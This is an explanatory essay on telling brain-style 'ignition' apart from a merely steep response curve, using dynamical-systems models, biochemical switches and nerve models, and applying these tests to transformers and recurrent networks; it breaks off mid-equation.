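# How to tell ignition from a steep response curve, in brains and in artificial networks

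## What ignition is, and what a steep response curve leaves undecided

Global neuronal workspace theory tries to explain what happens in the brain when a person becomes conscious of something, such as a word on a screen or a vowel in noise. It grew out of Bernard Baars's idea, from the 1980s, that the brain consists of many specialised processors that need a common channel to share their results. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux turned that idea into a hypothesis about neurons. They call a content's entry into the common channel ignition. This entry is abrupt and self-amplifying, and it leads to a state of activity that is sustained and widely shared.

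Much of the evidence for ignition comes from experiments near the threshold of perception. When a stimulus too faint to notice is made slightly stronger, the late part of the brain's response jumps. The jump may come from a switch between two states, as the theory requires, or from a mechanism with no separate states whose output rises steeply over that narrow range of inputs. Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, warned that earlier work might have confused the two. Researchers have begun to look for ignition in language models, where the same confusion is possible.

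### What the theory claims

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, restate global workspace theory in a commentary on research by the AI company Anthropic. Vision, language and motor control each run in fast, encapsulated circuits, and most of their work never reaches awareness. Conscious processing consists of temporarily selecting one piece of information and broadcasting it to all the receiving processors, so that any of them can use it. A network of neurons with long-range axons broadcasts the information, and amplifies and sustains the selected representation. These neurons lie throughout the brain but are denser in prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex.

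When a stimulus crosses the threshold into awareness, neural activity shifts into a sustained state after about 250 milliseconds, a change Dehaene and Naccache call a "self-amplifying bifurcation". This state involves prefrontal cortex and many other circuits, and it boosts activity in the circuits that first extracted the information. A subliminal stimulus triggers a limited, short-lived wave of activity in specialised circuits. At threshold, the same stimulus can produce either outcome from trial to trial.

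*Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* (2009) already included a lasting state among its three conditions for a visual stimulus to become conscious: perceptual areas must represent the stimulus explicitly, that representation must reach a minimum duration and intensity, and the resulting assembly of neurons must ignite into a self-sustained, reverberating state. *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* (2005) had shown in a simulation how this might work. In a single simulated column of cortex, activity barely outlasted the stimulus. When long-distance connections joined many columns, very brief stimuli still produced only a brief pulse, but stimuli beyond a critical duration produced activity that reverberated for considerably longer.

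Four properties are therefore at issue:

- Bistability: two stable states exist under one and the same input.
- Hysteresis: the response depends on whether the input came to its present value from below or from above.
- Self-sustaining activity: the system's own feedback keeps activity up after the input has ended.
- Bimodality: single-trial responses to the same nominal input have two peaks in their distribution.

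Dehaene and Naccache's wording fairly directly implies the last two. The first two follow if the ignited state is stable, but may not if it is only a long burst.

### A dimmer and a toggle switch

The terms in that list come from the mathematics of dynamical systems, and two lamps illustrate most of them. One lamp has a dimmer so sensitive that turning the knob one degree takes it from dark to full brightness. The other has an ordinary toggle switch, a lever with a spring behind it.

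A dynamical system, as Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define it, is a set of variables together with the rules for how they change over time. Its state is the value of those variables at one moment. The state of a bath, for most purposes, is its water level and temperature. For the dimmer a record of past states is useless: the brightness *r* depends only on the present knob setting *s*, so that *r* = *f*(*s*). Such a system is a memoryless function. The toggle needs the more general form that Durstewitz, Huys and Koppe (2018), in *Psychiatric Illnesses as Disorders of Network Dynamics*, give for systems that move in steps:

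*x*(*t*) = *F*(*x*(*t* − 1), *s*(*t*))

Here *x* is the lever's position and *s* is the push of a finger. The lever's next position depends on both its current position and the push.

This dependence allows feedback, in which a system's output returns to its own input. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, for example, it picks up the amplified sound, which gets louder each time round until it becomes a howl. Feedback that reinforces a change in this way is called positive. Khona and Fiete identify strong positive feedback as the general principle behind persistent activity in neural circuits, because it counteracts the decay that would otherwise return the neurons to rest. In the toggle, the spring provides positive feedback by pushing the lever further towards whichever side it already leans.

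A fixed point is a state that the system's dynamics leave unchanged, so that *x* = *F*(*x*, *s*) while the input *s* is constant. It is stable if small disturbances die away, as they do for a marble at the bottom of a bowl, and unstable if they grow, as they do for a pencil balanced on its tip. With no finger on it, the toggle has a stable fixed point at each end of its travel and an unstable one in between, where the spring pushes neither way.

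That unstable point is a threshold in the strict sense. *Relatively slow stochastic gene-state switching in the presence of positive feedback* uses the word this way for a gene circuit in which the protein level climbs until it saturates if it starts above a critical value, and falls to nearly zero if it starts below. A chair tipped onto its back legs has the same sort of threshold, because it drops back onto four legs if let go before the balance point and falls over if let go past it. The dimmer has a threshold only in the looser sense of a place on the dial where brightness changes fastest.

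A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a system's states as an input or parameter varies. For example, a plastic ruler squeezed lightly end to end between two palms has one stable shape, which is straight. Past a critical force, the straight shape becomes unstable, and the ruler bows to one side or the other. The dimmer has no bifurcation. It has exactly one brightness at every setting, however steeply the brightness rises from one setting to the next.

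The same contrast occurs inside cells. *Network switches and their role in circadian clocks* (del Olmo, Legewie and colleagues, 2024) compares response curves, which plot a system's response against the strength of the stimulus. Some molecular systems respond very steeply but have only one settled response to each stimulus. If positive feedback is strong enough, the curve can split into two branches, and turning the system on takes a stronger stimulus than keeping it on. With still stronger feedback, the system stays on even when the stimulus falls to zero.

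The toggle has all four of the properties above. When no one is touching the lever, the lamp may be on or off, depending on the last push. Once the lamp is on, it stays on after the finger is removed. If someone pushes the lever a hundred times with close to the critical force, it will end fully up on some attempts and fully down on the others.

The dimmer lacks the first three of these by construction. Bimodality is less clear-cut, because a trembling hand on the steep part of the dial also produces mostly darkness and mostly full light. *The stochastic behavior of a molecular switching circuit with feedback* calls this flicker "chatter", in which a steep response goes back and forth whenever its input fluctuates around the set point. A bistable switch has two separate thresholds, so a small fluctuation after switching does not switch it back. An excitable system can produce two kinds of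 outcome with only one resting state. A toilet, for example, does nothing when someone nudges the handle, but gives a full flush when someone presses it properly, then refills and returns to rest. So evidence for one of the four properties is not necessarily evidence for the others.

### Two mechanisms, one average curve

Suppose an experimenter turns both lamps off before each trial, raises the input a little from one trial to the next, and can see only how bright each lamp is shortly after each trial. Both lamps stay dark at low inputs, then come on within a narrow range of inputs. Their response curves may be indistinguishable, because the reset removes any effect of earlier trials.

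Averaging makes matters worse. Sergent and colleagues simulated a brain response that grows non-linearly around a single peak and one that bifurcates into high-activity and low-activity trials, and found that both could give a similar rise in mean activity around threshold. What differed was the variability from trial to trial, which peaked near threshold under the bifurcation model. (Their own recordings of people listening to vowels in noise showed such a peak in the late response.)

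A switch can also produce a shallow average response curve. If the stiffness of the toggle varies from trial to trial, the lever tips at a different force each time. Averaging these abrupt steps gives a gentle slope, and an experimenter who looked only at the slope would wrongly conclude that there was no switch.

### The parts of a language model

The language models discussed here are transformers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic study on which Dehaene and Naccache comment, briefly describes how a transformer works. The model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it maintains a vector, a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. At first this vector encodes little more than which token is at that position.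 It then passes through a fixed series of layers, each of which reads from the stream and adds something to it. Part of the addition comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and part comes from a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores are its prediction of the next token. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

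Information in a forward pass travels from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones, and no layer receives its own output back. A forward pass over the same text therefore produces the same activations, apart from numerical noise, whatever the model processed before. Dehaene and Naccache accordingly count the near-absence of autonomous recurrent activity as a key difference from the brain.

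Feedback can still come in by other routes, so that does not fully settle the question. A model generates text token by token, and each token becomes part of the input to the next pass. This is a real loop but a narrow one, because it carries only what has been written as a token. Attention also lets later positions retrieve internal representations from earlier ones. The same content may therefore appear repeatedly along a text without any activity sustaining it in between.

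Layers can also stand in for time steps. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a feedforward network can do what a recurrent network does for as many steps as it has layers. The recurrent network is the special case in which every layer has the same weights. Depth-recurrent models work this way, applying one block of layers repeatedly before they give an output. Because the block's output becomes its next input, the equation for the toggle applies almost literally, and it makes sense to ask how many stable fixed points there are.

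Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the part of a model's activations that is ready to be put into words. It accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in activations at any layer, yet the model relies on it for report and for flexible reasoning. To look for something like ignition, they replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of the input vectors for two countries. In early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, the activations stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched sharply at a particular blend.

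Dehaene and Naccache take this as a quick transition to an all-or-none representation, though they say ignition is still "to be fully demonstrated". Gurnee and colleagues call it unclear whether competition for the J-space mirrors ignition in the brain. Their caution seems right, because a sharp change along a series of blends is a steep response curve, and a feedforward network can produce one without any lasting states. Gurnee and colleagues also report a different kind of evidence, that responses to the most ambiguous blends fall into two groups across prompts. Dehaene and Naccache propose an experiment that would look for both kinds. It would present a stimulus at graded strengths, to see whether the J-space switches on abruptly, and "better still" a stimulus exactly at threshold, to see whether the responses divide in two.

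In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from steepness alone. Rahbar trained simple classifiers to read linguistic properties off the activations at each layer, fitted an S-shaped curve to their accuracy, and used the steepness of that curve as a measure of ignition. Classifiers trained on shuffled labels gave far lower values, 11.8 on average against 113.1, so the index reflects real linguistic information. But it may not measure ignition, because the curve shows how accuracy changes across layers, whereas the brain experiments vary the strength of a stimulus.

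More seriously, Rahbar's own requirements for ignition include recurrent activity that amplifies itself past a threshold, and ordinary transformers have no such recurrence within a forward pass. But they averaged 130.0 on the index, well above the 68.7 of a family of models without attention. If a system can score that high without this recurrence, a high score is not evidence that the recurrence is present.

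### Access and experience

Ignition concerns access, which is whether information becomes available for report, reasoning and the control of action. Philosophers distinguish this from phenomenal consciousness, which a state has if there is something it is like to be in it. Dehaene and Naccache doubt that the distinction will last. They think that being conscious of information is just having it enter the workspace, and they expect the supposedly hard problem of experience to dissolve once the processing is well enough understood. Even on their view, ignition is only one of several signatures of consciousness, along with limited capacity and the ability to self-monitor.

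Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience. They note that some theories tie consciousness to a system's physical causal structure or its biological substrate, and that findings about computation have no bearing on those theories. Someone who holds such a theory could accept that an artificial network is bistable, shows hysteresis, sustains its own activity and splits its responses into two groups at threshold, and still consistently deny that it experiences anything. If a network failed all of these tests, that would not settle whether it has experiences either, because its workspace might admit information by a route that brains do not use. Whether that difference matters for experience depends on the theory of consciousness one starts with.

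## Mechanisms that produce a sharp threshold, and how their predictions differ

One equation can behave like the dimmer or like the toggle switch, depending on a single number in it. It describes one unit, which could stand for a patch of cortex or for an element of an artificial network. The unit's activity *x* runs from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on):

τ d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + σ(*wx* + *I*)

The term −*x* makes activity decay, so an undriven unit loses about 63% of its activity in a time τ. The other term, the drive, adds the outside input *I* to the unit's own output, which feeds back with strength *w*. It passes the sum through the logistic function σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)), an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. Beer (1995) analysed small networks of units much like this one in *On the dynamics of small continuous-time recurrent neural networks*.

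The unit settles when decay and drive balance, at *x* = σ(*wx* + *I*). Plotting the settled *x* against *I* gives the response curve. Many of the inputs below are negative because a unit that excites itself needs negative input to keep its activity low at rest. Zero on the input scale is otherwise arbitrary.

Four mechanisms can make a response rise sharply: a steep function with no memory, feedback too weak to create a second state, feedback strong enough to create one, and an excitable system, which needs a second equation. (All-or-none reports can also arise further downstream, if a person or a model accumulates evidence and responds only when the total reaches a bound.)

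### A steep function with no memory

Setting *w* to zero removes the feedback. The settled response is then σ(*I*), which rises at its midpoint by 0.25 per unit of input and needs an input change of 4.39 to go from 10% to 90%. Multiplying the input by 20 before it reaches the unit raises the midpoint slope to 5 and shrinks that range to 0.22. Nothing limits the multiplication, so a function with no memory can be as steep as one likes. (The unit still takes a few τ to settle. It becomes strictly memoryless as τ shrinks to zero.)

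*An amplified sensitivity arising from covalent modification in biological systems* (Goldbeter and Koshland, 1981) describes how two ordinary enzymes could together produce a very steep response. One enzyme attaches a chemical tag to a protein and the other removes it. If there is so much protein that both enzymes are always busy, each works at top speed regardless of how much protein is left for it to act on. Even a slight difference in speed then leaves almost all of the protein tagged, or almost all of it untagged, depending on which enzyme is faster.

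They introduced the word "ultrasensitivity" for a response that is more sensitive to its stimulus than an ordinary enzyme's. An ordinary enzyme needs 81 times as much stimulus to go from 10% to 90% of its maximum. By their formula, an 18% increase is enough if each enzyme stays nearly saturated until only about a hundredth of the protein is left for it to act on. If *I* in the one-unit model is the natural logarithm of a concentration, the unit without feedback has exactly the response curve of an ordinary enzyme, and the 81-fold increase corresponds to a rise in *I* of 4.39, the natural logarithm of 81.

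Goldbeter and Koshland also put two of these tagging cycles in series, so that the protein tagged in the first cycle did the tagging in the second. Going from 10% to 90% required a 3.4-fold increase in stimulus after the first cycle, but only a 1.8-fold increase after the second. A forward pass also sends its input through many non-linear stages in series, so it could build up a steep response the same way, without feedback.

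A system with one state can also change abruptly in time. In another of their calculations, the ratio of the two enzymes' speeds rose gradually from 0.5 to 1.2, with a half-time of 70 seconds. The tagged fraction stayed low for a while and then rose sharply. When the ratio rose only to 0.8, there was no jump. The late jump happened when the slowly rising ratio reached the steep part of the curve, but someone who saw only the tagged fraction might mistake it for the start of a self-amplifying process.

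### Feedback too weak for a second state

Now let *w* be positive. A small increase in the input raises the drive by σ′ times as much, where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function at the unit's current activity. This extra activity returns through the feedback and adds *w*σ′ times itself, which returns in its turn, and so on. The sum 1 + *w*σ′ + (*w*σ′)² + … equals 1/(1 − *w*σ′) as long as *w*σ′ is less than 1. The slope of the steady response is therefore

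d*x*/d*I* = σ′/(1 − *w*σ′)

Differentiating *x* = σ(*wx* + *I*) with respect to *I* gives the same result. The product *w*σ′ is the loop gain, the share of a small disturbance that returns after one pass around the loop. For a settled unit, σ′ equals *x*(1 − *x*), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at the midpoint. With *w* = 3.8, the loop gain there is 0.95 and the slope is 0.25/0.05 = 5, compared with 0.25 without feedback. The memoryless function had the same slope when its input was multiplied by 20.

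The unit nevertheless has only one state for each input. Solving the steady-state equation for the input shows why:

*I* = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) − *wx*

The slope of this function is 1/(*x*(1 − *x*)) − *w*, and its first term is always at least 4. If *w* is less than 4, the slope is positive everywhere, so higher activity always requires higher input, and no two levels of activity can share an input.

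Feedback steepens the curve mostly around the midpoint, where the loop gain is highest. The midpoint slope grows twentyfold, but the input range over which the response rises from 10% to 90% shrinks only from 4.39 to 1.35. For an enzyme, a range of 1.35 corresponds to a 3.9-fold increase in concentration. Goldbeter and Koshland give 4.5-fold for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, so the response as a whole is not unusually steep.

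Weak feedback also slows the unit down. Call a small displacement from the steady state δ. Decay removes it while feedback returns *w*σ′ of it, so that

τ dδ/d*t* = −(1 − *w*σ′)δ

The displacement fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − *w*σ′), which is 20τ at the midpoint when *w* = 3.8. If τ were 10 milliseconds, the displacement would take 200 milliseconds to shrink to 37% of its initial size.

This slow recovery could be mistaken for the sustained activity of ignition. *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access* (Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues, 2025) describes frontal and parietal activity that lasts a few hundred milliseconds after a detected stimulus. But the unit recovers this slowly only when its resting input is close to −1.9, where it is already half on. If it rests at an activity of 0.1, the loop gain is 0.34 and small disturbances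 fade with a time constant of only 1.5τ. Weak feedback alone therefore doesn't explain well why an area would be nearly silent before a stimulus and strongly active long after it.

### Feedback strong enough for two states

When *w* exceeds 4, the slope 1/(*x*(1 − *x*)) − *w* becomes negative around the midpoint, and the response curve folds back on itself. The folds are where *x*(1 − *x*) = 1/*w*. For *w* = 6, they are at activities of 0.211 and 0.789, with inputs of −2.585 and −3.415 respectively. Between those two inputs, the unit has three steady states. At *I* = −3, for example, they are *x* = 0.071, 0.5 and 0.929.

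The loop gain determines which of the three states are stable. At 0.071 and 0.929 it is 0.39, so small disturbances fade with a time constant of 1.7τ. At 0.5 it is 1.5, so a small disturbance grows, at first by a factor of e every 2τ, until the unit approaches one of the outer states. The state at 0.5 corresponds to the toggle's balance point.

Bistability thus requires both *w* greater than 4 and an input inside the band between the folds. The band is narrow when *w* is just above 4, and widens from 0.03 at *w* = 4.2 to 0.31 at *w* = 5 and 0.83 at *w* = 6. A unit just past the boundary is mathematically bistable, but slight noise in the input, or a sweep in steps of 0.1, could easily hide the bistability.

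Positive feedback alone does not make a good switch. Ferrell and Xiong (2001), in *Bistability in cell signaling*, studied this problem to explain why a frog's immature egg cell matures either fully or not at all. They considered a protein whose active form activates more of the same protein. If the feedback is strong and grows in proportion to the amount of active protein, a single active molecule can set off the whole process, so the off state is unstable. Weaker feedback makes the off state stable but eliminates the on state.

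The remedy is to filter small amounts of activity out of the loop. An ultrasensitive feedback step does this because it barely responds until activity has built up. The reaction that switches the protein off can also do this if it outpaces activation at first and then saturates. In the one-unit model, the flat lower end of the logistic function is the filter.

Ferrell and Xiong's worked example also shows how a stimulus can switch the system on. With no stimulus, the off state is at zero, the threshold at 0.28 of full activity and the on state at 0.72. As the stimulus increases in equal steps, the off state rises to 0.06 and then 0.12, while the threshold falls to 0.26 and then 0.23. They meet at about 0.19 and disappear, leaving only the on state. This is called a saddle-node bifurcation. When the stimulus decreases again, the off state reappears, but the system stays in the on state. In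 the one-unit model with *w* = 6, the off state and the threshold meet in the same way at *I* = −2.585.

Later biochemists distinguished ultrasensitivity from bistability. *Ultrasensitivity and bistability in covalent-modification cycles with positive autoregulation* uses "ultrasensitivity" only for steep responses with a single steady state. According to *Ultrasensitive response motifs*, bistability generally needs an ultrasensitive step within a positive feedback loop or a double-negative one, in which two components suppress each other. A steep response may therefore be part of a bistable switch, but finding one does not show that the necessary feedback is present.

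### Hysteresis without persistence

Hysteresis and self-sustaining activity are distinct properties. In the one-unit model, one can occur without the other even when the feedback is the same.

As the input to the unit with *w* = 6 rises slowly from −4, activity increases gradually from 0.02 to 0.21, then jumps to 0.96 when the input passes −2.585. If the input then falls slowly, the unit stays on until −3.415, where its activity drops from 0.79 to 0.04. Between −3.415 and −2.585, the response depends on the direction of the sweep.

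Next, the input stays at a resting value except during a brief pulse, which raises it to 0 for 2τ. If the resting input is −3, the pulse lifts activity from 0.07 to about 0.84. That is above the unstable state at 0.5, so after the pulse activity rises to 0.929 and stays there. If the resting input is −4, the same pulse lifts activity to about 0.82. But there is no upper stable state at −4, so activity falls below 0.1 between four and five τ after the pulse.

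The unit is bistable at a resting input of −3 but not at −4, so a unit that switches off when the pulse ends may still be bistable over some other range of inputs. A pulse that is too short also leaves the unit off. From a resting input of −3, a pulse to 0 must last about 0.8τ to carry activity past 0.5.

If −3 is the lowest input available, the unit still switches on as the input rises, but no reduction within the available range switches it off. The irreversible cellular switches that del Olmo and colleagues describe behave the same way. Someone who expects hysteresis to appear as a loop with two visible jumps could miss it in such a switch.

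Klatzmann and colleagues found the same mechanism as in the example with a resting input of −3, but in a much larger model. They simulated 40 interacting areas of the macaque cortex and injected a 50-millisecond current into the primary visual area. On some trials, activity in the prefrontal and parietal areas reached a high state after about 200 milliseconds and stayed there. On others, it returned to baseline. The trials differed only in their random noise.

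To see why, they reduced the model to one area with two variables. Before the stimulus, this area had stable states at excitation levels near 0 and 0.5, with an unstable state near 0.2. The stimulus removed the low state, so activity began to climb towards the high one. When the stimulus ended, all three states returned. Activity then continued to the high state in trials where it had passed the unstable state, and fell back to the low state in the rest.

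How far this supports bistability in real brains is debatable. Klatzmann and colleagues fitted their model to make one prefrontal area bistable, so bistability there is an assumption. About 17 areas then behaved this way, which is more informative because the spread followed from the measured connections. But with the same anatomy and different settings for the receptor types and the cells that the connections target, the model either had no bistability or was bistable across the whole cortex. Evidently, we can't tell which mechanism is at work from a wiring diagram alone, even one with plenty of feedback.

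In the model, the high state lasted until the trial ended or the simulation removed a background "vigilance" signal, whereas the recorded activity lasts for a few hundred milliseconds. Such brief activity could come from a bistable network that is soon reset or from a network that never had a lasting on state.

### Excitable systems

The standard example of an excitable system is the FitzHugh-Nagumo model, a simplified description of a nerve cell's electrical impulse. It has a fast variable *v*, which resembles the voltage across the cell's membrane, and a slow recovery variable *r*. With commonly used constants, its equations are

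d*v*/d*t* = *v* − *v*³/3 − *r* + *I*

d*r*/d*t* = 0.08(*v* + 0.7 − 0.8*r*)

The first *v* on the right provides positive feedback, and the cubic term keeps *v* within bounds. When *v* is high, *r* slowly builds up and pulls *v* down again. With no input, the only fixed point, at *v* = −1.20 and *r* = −0.62, is stable. A sudden push that takes *v* to −0.7 soon dies away. A push to −0.5 sends *v* above 1.5, where it stays for a while before it drops below its resting value and then recovers. The recovery variable *r* largely determines how long the burst lasts, so a longer push does not produce a proportionately longer response.

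Freezing *r* at its resting value turns the model into a bistable switch. The equation for *v* then has stable fixed points at −1.20 and 1.99 and an unstable one at −0.79. The complete model is excitable because recovery destroys the upper state after a time. Ferrell and Xiong describe the nerve impulse in the same way. In their account, positive feedback through the sodium channels produces all-or-none firing, but the channels inactivate themselves, which breaks the feedback and resets the cell. So over a period much shorter than the recovery time, an excitable system can be very hard to tell from a bistable one.

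An excitable system may have no exact threshold. *Mathematical models of threshold phenomena in the nerve membrane* (FitzHugh, 1955) distinguishes three ways a nerve model can produce all-or-none behaviour. Some models have a discontinuity in their equations. Others have a saddle point, an unstable fixed point from which neighbouring states diverge towards different outcomes. The rest have what FitzHugh called a quasi-threshold, where the response is continuous but changes enormously over a very narrow range of stimuli.

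FitzHugh placed the most detailed model of the time, by Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, in the quasi-threshold class because it had only one fixed point. Kenneth Cole had located the model's threshold to one part in sixty thousand without finding an intermediate response. Starting voltages 0.1 microvolts apart led to peaks 98 millivolts apart. FitzHugh estimated the thermal noise in such a membrane at about 0.17 microvolts. Noise of that size would nearly always push the cell off the narrow strip of starting states that lead to intermediate responses, so in practice the model would look all-or-none.

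The simpler FitzHugh-Nagumo model has a softer quasi-threshold, and Scholarpedia's *FitzHugh-Nagumo model* lists the absence of all-or-none spikes among the phenomena the model explains. The article also describes a rebound, in which the cell can fire a burst after an input that held *v* below its resting value ends. The bistable unit cannot rebound in this way. If its input drops below −3 for a while and then returns to −3, its activity just rises back to the off state.

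How fast the input changes also matters. A sudden step from 0 to 0.3 sets off a burst in the FitzHugh-Nagumo model, but a slow enough rise to the same value does not, because *r* has time to adjust and the resting state shifts with the input. The bistable unit switches on at −2.585 however slowly the input rises. A slow sweep is therefore a good way to see a bistable unit switch, but it may not trigger a burst in an excitable one.

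With a steady input above about 0.33, the resting state of the FitzHugh-Nagumo model becomes unstable and the model produces one burst after another. Brown University's *The FitzHugh-Nagumo Model* shows the state spiralling away from this unstable equilibrium. Some excitable systems, however, are bistable, because rest and repetitive firing are both stable under the same steady input. *Hysteresis bifurcation and application to delayed Fitzhugh-Nagumo neural systems* (2020) describes these as the two classic states into which a neural system settles, and classifies the bifurcations that produce hysteresis.

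Artificial networks can be excitable too. *Excitable Networks for Finite State Computation with Continuous Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) analyses a two-unit network in which lowering one connection strength creates a pair of fixed points through a saddle-node bifurcation. The network makes its transition spontaneously on one side of this bifurcation and needs a perturbation on the other. This result concerns recurrent networks and does not carry over to a single forward pass.

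The definition of ignition does not seem to exclude an excitable burst. Such a burst is abrupt and self-amplifying, and if recovery takes several hundred milliseconds, it is also sustained for about as long as the activity in the experiments. If it counts as ignition, the important distinction is between systems whose own feedback carries activity onwards once it passes some point, which include excitable and bistable systems, and systems that only respond steeply. Tests for a second stable state would then be too strict for ignition, although they remain the right tests for bistability.

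### The predictions side by side

The table shows when each mechanism would produce a positive result on each of five tests. "The band" is the range of inputs over which a bistable system has two stable states.

| Test | Memoryless steep function | Feedback too weak for two states | Excitable system | Bistable system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep response | Yes, if its gain is high | Yes, near the midpoint, if *w* is just below 4 | Yes, for the size of the burst after a sudden push from rest | Yes, if the threshold varies little between trials |
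| Two kinds of trial outcome | Only if varying input straddles the steep part | Only if varying input straddles the steep part for long enough to settle | Yes, if trials fall on both sides of the threshold and the measurement catches the burst | Yes, if trials fall on both sides of the unstable state and have had time to separate |
| Activity outlasts the input | No | Only as a fading trace, which is long if the resting input is near the midpoint | Yes, for one burst | Yes, if the resting input lies in the band and the pulse carries activity past the unstable state |
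| Hysteresis | No | Only as a lag that disappears in a slow sweep | Not in a slow sweep, unless rest and repetitive firing coexist | Yes, if the sweep passes an edge of the band and noise does not switch the system early |
| Two stable states under one input | No | No | No, unless rest and repetitive firing coexist | Yes, if the input lies in the band |

The mechanisms also differ in how long they can delay a response. If a pulse leaves activity in the bistable unit at *I* = −3 just above 0.5, the distance from 0.5 grows by a factor of e every 2τ, so each tenfold reduction in the starting distance adds 2τ × ln 10, or 4.6τ, to the delay. FitzHugh pointed out that with a saddle this delay grows without limit as the stimulus approaches threshold, whereas with a quasi-threshold it has a maximum. He also warned that random variation in a nerve's delays makes it impossible to decide between the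 two from any finite number of experiments. The comparison is easier in an artificial network because an experimenter can set its starting state to many decimal places, although rounding error limits how close to threshold it can start.

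## Choosing the input, the state variable and the time axis in an artificial network

The one-unit model has a defined input *I*, activity *x* and time *t*. A language model has thousands of activations at every layer, and its computation moves both up the layers and along the text. An experimenter therefore has to choose what to treat as *I*, *x* and *t* before running any test, and these choices can determine the result. *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (Kanai, 2026) sets a similar requirement for a method of locating workspaces in networks. Researchers must declare the measure of the state, the time step and the boundary of the system before they interpret a score.

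### Layers, tokens and iterations

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, describes a language model as having three time axes: its layers, its training steps and the tokens it generates. Training changes the weights, so of these only layers and tokens matter for tests on a finished model. Depth-recurrent models and recurrent networks offer another time axis, the repeated application of the same map.

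Along the layers, the residual stream changes by

*x*(ℓ + 1) = *x*(ℓ) + *f*(*x*(ℓ), ℓ)

where *x* stands for the vectors at all token positions and *f* is what layer ℓ adds to them. Because every layer has its own weights, *f* depends on ℓ as well as on *x*. Layer 11 may change a vector that layer 10 leaves alone, so it is unclear what a fixed point would be. Farid adds that the number of steps is small, between 6 and about 100, so concepts that describe long-run behaviour need finite-time replacements.

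The equation also has no decay term, so a vector in the residual stream stays there until some layer cancels it, whereas activity in the one-unit model dies out without feedback. If a content can be decoded from layer 10 through to layer 60, that is therefore not evidence that anything is sustaining it.

When the time axis runs along the text, the context carries over from one forward pass to the next, or equivalently a cache of intermediate vectors for every earlier token. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) treats this cache as the transformer's hidden state, and notes that it grows in proportion to the length of the text, while a recurrent network's state stays the same size. Since the context only gets longer, the model never returns to an earlier state. Farid concludes that claims about loops and attractors during generation can only be about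 the most recent tokens.

In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) used tokens as the time axis, recording 128 activations in GPT-2-medium at each of 256 generated tokens. The model answered reasoning prompts in some runs and repeated a word as instructed in others. In the remaining runs, it chose its tokens very randomly or had damaged upper layers. They combined two measures from brain research into one index, which was highest for reasoning and lowest for repetition. However, each activation partly reflects the token just written, so a model that keeps writing "hello" produces a repetitive recording even if it has no rhythm of its own. Ugail and Howard acknowledge that they did not control for such differences in output. They also describe the overlapping results as continuous variation rather than discrete states, so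 the study does not support a switch.

Iterations are the time axis most like the toggle's. In *Parallelizable memory recurrent units*, De Geeter, Lambrechts and colleagues (2026) consider recurrent networks that update their state many times on one fixed input. The update map is also fixed, so one can ask where the state settles and whether that depends on where it starts.

The choice of axis can change a result considerably. For example, the depth-recurrent model Huginn-3.5B scored 111.0 on Rahbar's steepness index along its layers and 234.8 along its iterations.

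### A forward pass depends only on its complete input

A deterministic forward pass computes a function *y* = *G*(*u*), where the complete input *u* includes every token in the context, any image, and any noise that the experimenter adds. Suppose someone tests for hysteresis by raising the blend of two words from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and then lowering it again, with a fresh pass at each step. The response at 0.5 is *G*(0.5) in both directions, whatever the weights are. If they instead write the whole sweep into a single prompt, the two responses at 0.5 may differ, but so do their complete inputs, because the second 0.5 has more text in front of it.

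For the same reason, one complete input cannot produce two outcomes. If repeated runs split into two groups, then something in *u* varied, the software drew different tokens after the pass, or rounding errors differed. The two groups that Gurnee and colleagues found across prompts came from different inputs, since each prompt is a different complete input. Such a split may still help explain how the model resolves ambiguity, but a steep function could produce it.

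Hysteresis and bistability need a state that carries over from one step to the next. Carrying a state over is not sufficient, though, as state-space models show. These are recurrent language models, such as Mamba, that avoid attention. *State-space Models with Layer-wise Nonlinearity are Universal Approximators with Exponential Decaying Memory* (2023) gives the update within one layer as

*h*(*k* + 1) = *Wh*(*k*) + *Ux*(*k* + 1)

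where *h* is the state, *x* is the input, and *W* and *U* are matrices. Take two copies of this layer with different pasts and give them the same inputs from now on. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the inputs and leaves *d*(*k* + 1) = *Wd*(*k*), where *d* is the difference between the two states. If *W* shrinks every vector by a tenth, only 0.5% of the difference remains after 50 steps. The non-linear functions between layers do not change this, because once the lower layer's copies agree, the layer above receives the same input in both.

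De Geeter and colleagues therefore class state-space models as having one stable state and fading memory. They extend this conclusion to gated recurrent networks whose gates do not depend on the past state and never close completely.

A fading memory can still leave a gap between the responses to an upward and a downward sweep. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) gave agents an explicit emotional state that persisted between steps, and measured the area between its decline and recovery. The area was zero by construction without persistence, 4.36 with simple persistence and 21.19 with the highest inertia. Slow recovery alone can produce an area that grows with inertia, so these numbers aren't evidence of a second stable state.

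Non-linear recurrence can produce one. De Geeter and colleagues illustrate this with a single unit:

*h*(*n*) = (1 − *c*)*h*(*n* − 1) + *c* tanh(*x* + (β + 1)*h*(*n* − 1))

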